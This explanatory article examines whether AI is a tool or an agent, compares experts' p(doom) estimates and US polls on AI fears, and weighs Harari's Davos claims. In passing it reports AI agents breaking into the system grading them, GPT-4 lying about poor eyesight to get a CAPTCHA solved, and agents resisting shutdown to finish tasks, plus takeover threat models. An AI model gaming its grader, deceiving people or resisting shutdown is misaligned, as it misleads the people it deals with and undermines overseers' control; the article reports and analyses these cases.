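# Is AI a Tool, an Agent or a Deadly Weapon? How Experts and the Public Rate the Danger

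## Tools, agents, weapons and estimates of doom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. Since 2022, most public argument about AI has concerned language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. Specialists disagree to an unusual degree about how dangerous these systems and their successors are. Some put the chance that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity near zero, others near certainty. Much of this gap reflects real differences of opinion about the technology, but some of it arises because "agent", "weapon" and "doom" each have several meanings and speakers rarely say which one they mean.

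### Tools and agents

A tool acts only as its user directs and has no goals of its own. A pocket calculator, for example, adds the numbers that someone keys in and then does nothing until the next key press. An agent chooses its own actions towards a goal and acts on the world over many steps. A driverless taxi is an agent because, once the passenger gives an address, it picks the route, brakes for a cyclist and goes round a closed road without further instruction.

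Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, distinguished tools from agents by comparing a gun with a pit bull. In a June 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he argued that a gun has no good or bad effect until a person uses it, whereas a pit bull can decide to hurt someone. Fridman replied that it depends on what one means by "agent", since he saw no company investing in systems that make decisions with no human involved. He had a point about the word, because a self-driving taxi chooses its steps but the passenger chooses the destination, so in one respect it still behaves like a tool. Yampolskiy fears an agent whose goal differs from the one that people gave it.

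A language model on its own, as in a simple chat window, is closer to a calculator than to an agent. It takes in text, computes a continuation and stops. Developers can turn the same model into an agent by connecting it to an ordinary computer program that acts on its output. To book the cheapest train to Vienna on Friday, for example, the program gives the model that goal in writing, along with a list of software tools it can use, such as a web search and a payment form. The model produces a request to search for trains on that date. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then produce a request to open one operator's page and, if that train is full, a request to try the next. The loop ends when the model's output reports a purchase or the program reaches a limit on time or money. The model is still continuing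 a text at every step, but its output now leads to actions, and nobody chose the intermediate steps in advance.

Most estimates of the chance of catastrophe concern agents more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. There is no agreed threshold for AGI. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the systems of 2024 were already smarter than an average person, averaged over common human tasks. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) acknowledge that some prominent people think AGI has arrived, but they use a higher bar, "transformative AI", which must do every economically valuable task better than people can.

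Alignment ordinarily means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Growiec and Prettner use a more demanding definition, in which an aligned system has goals compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that faithfully served a developer who wanted to poison a city would be aligned in the ordinary sense but badly misaligned in theirs.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means. An agent meant to cure a disease and one meant to run a steelworks would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off. Growiec and Prettner list these shared means as self-preservation, resources, efficiency and better technology. On their account, an AI takeover requires no hostility or consciousness, only a conflict between the AI's objectives and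 ours over something like energy. They limit the claim to open-ended goals. The train-booking agent has a goal it can finish, and it has little reason to preserve itself after that.

### Three senses of "deadly weapon"

Someone who calls AI a deadly weapon may mean that people use it to kill, as when a terrorist uses a language model to help make a pathogen. The phrase can also refer to AI in military weapons, such as software that picks a drone's targets. Or it can refer to a system that itself decides to do harm, against the wishes of its makers and operators.

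*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, classifies both a terrorist's pathogen and a military drone as misuse, meaning harm that people deliberately do with AI. In such cases, the system may work exactly as its designers planned. The chapter reserves "misalignment" for systems that pursue goals at odds with what people wanted. News coverage tends to use the same division. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that experts generally worry about humans weaponising very powerful AI or losing control of it.

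So a tool can be deadly, and calling AI a tool does not establish whether it is safe. Military AI also fits the tool–agent distinction badly. A drone that selects its own target is an agent by the definition above, but a commander sent it, and it causes the death the commander wanted. Some harms involve no weapon in any of these senses. Grey and Segerie describe "systemic" risks, such as mass unemployment or a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines, which can occur without any person or AI system intending them. People who give an estimate of doom may not say whether it includes these risks.

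### What p(doom) leaves unsaid

Such an estimate is usually called p(doom), after the mathematical notation for a probability. It measures how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a disaster for humanity, though some critics deny that such numbers mean anything. The term seems to date from 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, cites a 2023 New York Times article in tracing it to a Boston programmer in the same year, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and has warned about advanced AI for some twenty years. Journalists took up the term in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. It spread much further in September 2026, when a post by Evan Hubinger of the AI company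 Anthropic set off a public quarrel, recounted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

A listener who hears only a percentage cannot know which outcome the speaker means, by what date, or whether the speaker assumes that someone builds AGI or that present safety efforts continue.

Differences over which outcome counts as doom cause the most confusion. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, whether or not anyone dies. "Existential catastrophe" covers both, along with any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie distinguish it from disasters that strike a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery. A reader's comment beneath Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives an example of the confusion. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, thinking of disempowerment.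 Bob answers that his is 5%, thinking of extinction. Bob also considers disempowerment 95% likely, but he accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Their estimates of disempowerment therefore differ by only 5 points, but Alice goes away believing that they are 85 points apart.

The timeframes for p(doom) vary just as much. King's list of its possible meanings includes death within five to ten years and death within 80 to 200 years, and he notes that Fridman apparently means death from AI at any time. For a given outcome, a longer timeframe can only raise the figure. When Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy first asked for the timeframe, and Fridman settled on a hundred years.

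Growiec and Prettner use notation to show whether an estimate assumes AGI. They write p(doom) for the probability without that assumption, which they say typically refers to extinction within this century, and p(doom|TAI) for the probability if transformative AI (TAI) arrives. Someone who doubts that anyone will build such a system can consistently give a low p(doom) and a high p(doom|TAI). For someone who is sure it is coming, the two probabilities are the same, provided they cover the same period.

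A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that people quote p(doom) as though it were a constant of physics, when it depends on what governments and companies do. For example, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he saw a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build, but about a 50% chance if nobody made any effort to avoid it.

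The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a person gives AGI this century a 60% chance, existential catastrophe given AGI a 20% chance, and extinction given such a catastrophe a 30% chance. Suppose also, for simplicity, that AI can cause such a catastrophe only by way of AGI. Then:

- existential catastrophe, given AGI: 20%
- existential catastrophe this century: 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%
- extinction this century: 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 3.6%

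That person can truthfully report 20%, 12% or 3.6% as a p(doom). It is harder to notice when people with different beliefs report the same number. A second person might give AGI only a 15% chance and catastrophe given AGI an 80% chance, which also comes to 12%. The two would want quite different things from a government, because the first thinks AGI is likely and probably manageable, while the second thinks it is unlikely but would probably be catastrophic.

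### Estimates made before 2026

Six well-known participants in the debate gave the following answers between 2023 and 2025. Several have spoken again since, so these are historical positions.

| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99.9% to 99.999999%, as reporters gave it | AI wipes out humanity, enslaves it or similar | 100 years in one report, none in another | Someone builds superintelligence |
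| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Before September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the person he was talking to | That person's lifetime, by implication | None stated |
| Dario Amodei | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None stated | None; allows for human-level AI not arriving soon |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | Efforts at prevention continue |
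| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Efforts at prevention continue |
| Yann LeCun | 2023 | No number | AI takes over the world | None | None |

Yampolskiy's estimate is the hardest to pin down. TweakTown gives it in a headline, *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*, while Business Insider reports 99.9% within a hundred years and cites the Fridman interview. In the interview's opening, however, the number comes from Fridman, who says 99.99%. Asked directly, Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligence would require software that never fails over a century or more, which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The figures are perhaps best read as a way of expressing that impossibility, on the condition that superintelligence is built, since he also holds that humanity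 can avoid the outcome by not building it.

Yudkowsky gave his 99.5% estimate to the journalist Kevin Roose at their first meeting, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of Roose's September 2025 profile for the New York Times. This matches his 2022 view of AGI "killing literally everyone", which AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI, records as a probability of about 1. By 2025 he had turned against such estimates and told Roose that people should stop making them up. His book with Nate Soares, published that year, instead makes the conditional claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* warned that such conditions can mislead, because developers will have other techniques by the time they can build a superintelligence, and a listener who forgets the condition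 may come away with far too high a figure.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave his 25% estimate on stage when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hates. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) also quotes him as giving a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no probability for a middling future, so he was probably sorting outcomes into two rough categories.

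Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, explained his 20% estimate to Australia's ABC News. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI systems, or people, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. His estimate therefore includes human misuse of AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares's claim does not depend on.

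LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, belongs in the table without a percentage. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes him calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Published lists often put his estimate below 0.01%, alongside a remark that such a disaster is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. He clearly thinks the risk is tiny, but the asteroid comparison doesn't support such a precise figure.

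Christiano was far more careful than the others, and his figures show how much an estimate depends on the definition of doom. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts his 22% for AI takeover as 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by the smarter systems that those build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. On these numbers, many people could survive a takeover. His 46% for an irreversibly spoiled future includes the 22% and the 9%, plus 15 points for futures that go wrong in other ways. Christiano held all these estimates in the same month, and newspapers chose freely among such numbers. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of a 10–20% range that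 he had mentioned on a podcast, while a headline in the Independent that May used 50%. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and admitted that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

In 2024 Hinton put the risk above 50% (quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies). That figure was his own impression, and he lowered it to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Both answers are honest, but someone who hears only one can't tell whether it includes that adjustment.

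Longer lists of estimates come with warnings. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns to halt AI development, notes that definitions differ and that speakers often give no time horizon. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a similar caution and marks the people who lead companies that build the most advanced systems. People get onto such lists because they are famous or because their number is startling, so neither list is a sample of expert opinion. Finding out what specialists as a group believe requires asking many of them the same question and then reducing the answers to a single figure.

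### Median and mean

The median and the mean are two common ways to summarise a set of estimates, and on this subject they give very different results. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. If nine experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 95%, the median is the fifth answer, 5%. The sum is 162, so the mean is 18%, higher than seven of the nine answers. If the most worried expert changed their answer from 95% to 10%, the mean would fall to about 8.6% and the median would still be 5%. Many estimates of the probability of catastrophe are close to zero and cannot go below it, while a few approach 100% and raise the mean.

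The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks, but the mean can still be useful. Someone who trusted all nine experts equally and couldn't tell which of them was right would have reason to act on the mean of 18%, because the two alarmed experts might be the ones who understand the matter.

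## How the public describes and rates AI

Few members of the public have a p(doom), but researchers can learn something about what people think AI is by asking them what it resembles. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in twelve of the months from May 2023 to August 2024. Each person was told there were no wrong answers and completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". After removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, the researchers had about 11,800 comparisons.

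### What people compare AI to

To sort the answers, the researchers used software that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups based on how similar their numbers were. The researchers discussed these groups and merged them into 20. For example, they combined answers about a chef combining ingredients with answers about stringing ideas together, and named the result "synthesizer". They then added each remaining answer to the most similar group if it was close enough, which brought the total number of grouped answers to 10,629.

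People most often compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (1,233 answers), followed by a brain (1,187), a search engine (1,029), an assistant (941) and a robot (886). The thief in the study's title was the least common of the twenty comparisons. The 57 people (0.5%) who chose it had in mind AI that copies other people's writing and art or takes their jobs.

About a third of the answers describe AI as a tool and about a third as an agent, so it is unclear which view is more common among Americans. The groups for objects that someone operates or consults (tool, search engine, computer and library) total 3,730 answers, and those for beings that act for themselves (assistant, robot, genie, child, teacher, friend, animal, god, folklore character and thief) total 3,872. This sorting is rough, since an assistant also follows instructions.

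The researchers also scored every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they blanked out the word "AI" and used a language model to estimate which pronoun belonged in the gap:

human-likeness = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

In "AI is a teacher", "he" is more probable than "it", so the ratio is above 1 and the score is above 0, which means the answer counts as human-like. Warmth here means seeming friendly and well-meaning, and competence means seeming capable. The researchers took lists of words that earlier studies had tied to warmth or coldness, averaged the numbers for the warm words and subtracted the average for the cold ones. The result was a direction running from cold to warm, and they measured how closely each answer aligned with it on a scale from −1 to 1. They did the same for competence. "A wise old friend" scored as warm and competent, and "shoddy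 thief" scored as neither.

The great majority of answers scored as both warm and competent, but a warm score doesn't mean the person felt safe. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but may suddenly bite. This is plainly a warning, but the method rated it as warm, presumably because of words like "gentle" and "loving".

Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Comparisons with computers and search engines became less common, while comparisons with assistants, teachers, friends, robots and gods became more common. The shift from things to characters was only partial, since comparisons with libraries and mirrors also became more common. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who compared it to a thief tended to be less trusting and less willing. Together, metaphors and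 scores accounted for about a fifth of the differences between people in trust (r² = 0.21) and willingness to adopt AI (r² = 0.18). That is respectable for a single sentence of free text, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The study is weaker evidence about fear. The researchers asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", which invites people to describe a mechanism rather than name a threat. Their participants matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but all had signed up to an online platform, so they may be more comfortable with software than most people. The data also end in August 2024. That summer, 33% of US adults used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and by February 2026 the share was 49%.

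### More harm than good

Opinion polls ask about fear directly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys from that year, all with participants drawn at random from telephone numbers or addresses. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for because they can be unreliable. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked its random panel the question, only 3% did.

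In all five surveys, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones. The table shows four of them. The Gallup figure for negative views comes from Semafor, and the Ipsos figures come from ABC News' report of the poll, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The fifth survey is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. In an earlier poll by the center, described in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade and 17% expected it to do so positively.

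| Pollster and date (2026) | Adults asked | What they rated | Negative | Positive | Middle answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned | Yes; 37% chose it |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | 3,270 | Harm against good | Nearly 40% | 9% | Yes |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Harm against good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | No |
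| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | No |

The negative share is similar in three of the four results, but the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, probably mostly because of whether people were offered a middle answer. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, while Ipsos made them choose between good and bad. People who would take a middle answer seem mostly to choose the positive one when they have to pick, though the two polls aren't fully comparable because Pew asked about feelings and Ipsos about effects on society. Someone who wanted to alarm an audience could truthfully cite Pew to say that the worried outnumber the enthusiastic by nearly six to one, but in the Ipsos figures the ratio is about 1.4 to one.

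Offering a "not sure" option seems to matter less, at least on the question of speed. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. In February, Pew Research Center had asked a similar question but allowed people to say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Still, 63% answered "too quickly", while 2% answered "too slowly" and 19% "about the right pace". The polls were seven months apart, but people who think AI is moving too fast seem surer of their answer than everyone else.

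People's views on what to do about AI depend heavily on the options a poll offers. In a mid-September Politico poll, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options. In that poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Apparently, many people who would choose a pause over continuing prefer a slowdown when it is offered.

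Public concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then leveled off, even as the technology kept improving. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over the same period, the parties changed places. Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats. The technology was the same for both parties, so politics must account for part of the change.

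Americans are also gloomier about AI than much of the world. Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans call AI's present effect on society negative, 10% call it positive, and a majority call it mixed. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, explains that rich countries with many daily users of AI tend to fear more for the future.

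### How many people fear extinction

The share of people who think AI could end humanity ranges from 27% to 73% across polls from a period of about five months in 2026. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) presents the lowest figure, which is from a poll by the magazine The Argument. The sample size for the Quinnipiac poll is from the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
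|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | It is likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults; half of them for some questions | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults online | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
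| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The share grows as the claim gets weaker. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks the chance is 2% can sensibly be somewhat concerned. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. The question's wording supports that reading, but not the stronger claim that most Americans expect AI to kill them.

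Counting only the strong answers brings the four polls' results much closer together. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were "very concerned". In Politico's, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%. Together with the 33% and 27% in the other two polls, these results suggest that about a third of Americans take the danger of extinction seriously, whatever the exact question. None of these numbers is a probability, but a forecasting project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked members of the public to estimate probabilities.

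The autumn polls also came just after the extinction warnings of September 2026, while The Argument's poll came before them, which may explain a few points of the difference. The change over several years varies greatly by political leaning. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

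People who say extinction is likely don't necessarily act as though they believe it. A quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their two most important issues. Jain concludes that almost nobody seems too concerned. Some of those voters may think their vote can't do anything about it, or may have given an answer they had never thought through. AI ranks much higher when people rate their fears instead of their political priorities. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

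Everyday dangers worry more people than extinction does. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computers, 65% that it will eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Extinction had the lowest figure, 33%, of the risks that The Pulse of NH lists.

In September, Quinnipiac asked something close to the tool-or-agent question: whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans using AI were the greater concern for 52% of respondents, and autonomous agents were for 33%. Because respondents had to pick one, the results don't show how many fear both.

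### The public beside the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. Pew asked both groups some of the same questions. It found the experts by listing authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which ranged from technical research to business, ethics and government.

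| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
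| AI is unlikely to do so | 18% | 46% |

The experts were much more optimistic than the public, but one in five thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans, a large share for people who work on the technology. McClain and colleagues did not ask about extinction here, and a respondent could take "major harm" to mean anything from widespread fraud to a war. The two groups agree on more than is apparent from the table. Slightly more experts than members of the public were worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%), and more expected AI to harm elections (61% against 50%). Over half of each group had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly.

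A lack of understanding may not fully explain why the public fears AI more than experts do. Experts also have more to gain from AI, and they chose to work on it. They differ sharply among themselves too, in ways that knowledge alone is unlikely to explain. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of women, and 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in private business. The expert percentages are unweighted, so they describe the people who replied and may not describe the whole field.

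Pew's figures for the public have hardly changed since 2024, with 52% more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned in June 2026. The expert figures in the comparison still date from 2024, so they can't show whether experts remain as confident after the events of 2026.

### Using AI and fearing it

Many people both find AI useful and fear it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 34% thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 73% were concerned about human survival. These add up to 107%, so at least 7% of respondents must have given both answers, and the overlap is probably much larger. Pew Research Center found that 49% used chatbots and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12% did both.

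These answers are consistent because the questions concern different things. People asked about chatbots think of a product they used recently. In that Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. People asked about society also consider the effects of everyone else using AI, including employers and fraudsters. On that question, 40% expected a negative effect over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. Their expectations for their own lives over the same period fell in between, with 31% expecting harm and 23% benefit. Ipsos also found people more positive about AI in their own lives, with 50% calling it good for them and only 42% calling it good for society. Questions about human survival concern systems that don't exist yet, so a good experience with today's chatbots is poor evidence of whether those systems will be dangerous.

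A 33-year-old woman in Missouri, interviewed by the Washington Post and quoted in iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, is an everyday example of this combination. She used AI to help her deal with a legal dispute over housing that she had struggled to handle alone. But she has also mistaken AI-made videos for real ones and felt deceived, and she doesn't want her two children to use AI in place of human contact.

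Using AI seems to go with less fear of it, at least within the United States. In the Chapman survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of Americans who had seen AI in use but never used it expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, against 47% of all Americans. Familiarity may calm people, or those who dislike AI may avoid it, and neither poll can separate the two explanations. Young adults don't fit either one well. Americans under 30 use AI more than older Americans do, yet Pew found that 48% of them expected it to harm society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. They may have more reason to worry about the next 20 years because they will need to find or keep a job for most of that time.

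Many people seem to want AI to stay a tool, with a person checking what it does. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Most respondents (81%) wanted to rely on both, while 14% wanted to rely on a human alone and 3% on AI alone (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

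## Harari's claim that AI is an agent, and the reply that it is a tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, best known for *Sapiens*, thinks AI is no longer a tool. He told political and business leaders so at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. A knife is a tool, he argued in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or murder someone. AI, he said, is "a knife that can decide by itself" which to do.

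The comparison resembles Yampolskiy's gun and pit bull, but Harari developed it further. He said that AI can learn and change by itself, can invent new kinds of knives, music, medicine and money, and can lie. He also said that AI agents have shown they can acquire a will to survive. He expects AI to take over everything that consists largely of words, including laws, books and religions. He ended by asking the leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons.

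In the discussion afterwards, Harari told the legend of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that their employers were weak and divided, and took the country for themselves. He complained that leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries but overlook it when they bring in AI to fight their wars.

### What each claim would need

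Harari cited no studies, and his claims need quite different kinds of evidence.

AI systems can decide how to carry out a task, but it is doubtful that they choose their own ends. A train-booking agent decides which operator's page to open, and a tester can confirm this by giving it the same instruction on two days and comparing the steps it takes. Choosing whether to use a knife for lunch or murder, however, is a choice of ends. To show that an AI system makes that kind of choice, someone would have to find it pursuing a goal that no user, developer or hidden instruction gave it. Some of the misbehaviour that made news in 2026 seems to lie between the two. OpenAI's agents broke into the system that was grading them although nobody had asked them to, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. They chose that step themselves, but they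 were presumably working towards a good grade. A closer comparison than the knife would be a kitchen robot that is told to make a salad and injures the person blocking the fridge.

The claim that AI changes by itself is only partly right. A language model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and in ordinary use those numbers stay fixed until the developer trains it again. But an agent can still learn in a modest way if it saves notes as it works and reads them later, which can change how it behaves.

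Invention is easier to test, because specialists can check whether a result is new and whether it works. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved by playing against itself and reached positions that weren't in the human games it had learned from. But a system can invent without choosing its own goals. Although AlphaGo found new ways to win, it only ever played Go.

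Language models often make false statements by mistake, so a false statement should count as a lie only if it serves a goal and there is some sign that the system had the truth available. A 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 meets both conditions. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and the worker it approached asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then told the worker that it had poor eyesight. This was deception in the behavioural sense, which doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the case to argue that language models already take initiative.

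Harari's claim that AI has a will to survive has the weakest support. He argued that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. But evolution shaped animals by killing those that failed to protect themselves, whereas developers shape language models mainly by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. An agent with no drive to survive could still avoid shutdown because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, an example of instrumental convergence. Such an agent should stop resisting once the task is done, while one with a drive to survive should continue. Only continued resistance would support Harari's claim, though either motive could make an agent hard to switch off during a task.

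### Two replies

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, had already answered the argument in August 2025, after Harari made it on the American television programme *The Daily Show*. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) describes three ways people talk about AI. Some treat it as a competitor that will displace human workers and artists and may one day surpass us. Margaryan puts Harari among them and links this view to transhumanism, a movement to improve human bodies and minds with technology. Others treat AI as a collaborator, in phrases such as "hybrid intelligence". Margaryan objects that collaborators need a similar status, including a similar capacity for intentions and moral responsibility, which present AI systems lack. She prefers the third way, which treats AI as a tool that a person uses to reach a goal they have set.

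Her case depends on defining an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and can reflect on itself. She says machines can't currently do these things. She argues that when people credit a machine with agency, they take agency away from individuals and in practice give it to whoever designs and controls the machine. For example, a bank that tells a customer "the algorithm refused your loan" draws attention away from the managers who chose the algorithm. She also warns that people can become too dependent on tools and on the logic that designers have built into them.

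Some of Margaryan's argument is about how people should treat AI rather than what AI is. She writes that it "should remain firmly under human control", and Harari could agree with that but still fear that it won't.

University teachers rejected most of the Davos speech in *Simular conversaciones no es suficiente* ("Simulating conversations is not enough"), published in El País in February 2026. They say present models process text and images statistically and have no goals, desires or drive to survive. They see no evidence that models decide anything, or have learned to lie in the way Harari suggests. AI cannot change by itself, they argue, because people write its code, choose its architecture and prepare its data. A week after Davos, Harari had pointed to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents appeared to debate religion and philosophy, as a sign that AI was mastering language. The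 teachers reply that people seem to have started and steered many of its most popular posts, and that software agents have existed for more than forty years.

The teachers also worry that such speeches help technology companies gain influence over laws and institutions. Their example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. The Commission later acknowledged that she had relied on claims by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. The teachers accept some of Harari's warnings, such as the danger of handing our learning over to AI. They trace these dangers to how companies design the technology, who deploys it and for what purpose.

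Critics also doubt that mastering words is enough to run the world, since somebody has to change nappies and maintain railway lines. Harari partly answered this in Davos. Soldiers and engineers do the physical work, he said, but it takes words to get thousands of strangers to cooperate. A system that uses words better than we do might therefore direct the people who maintain the railways.

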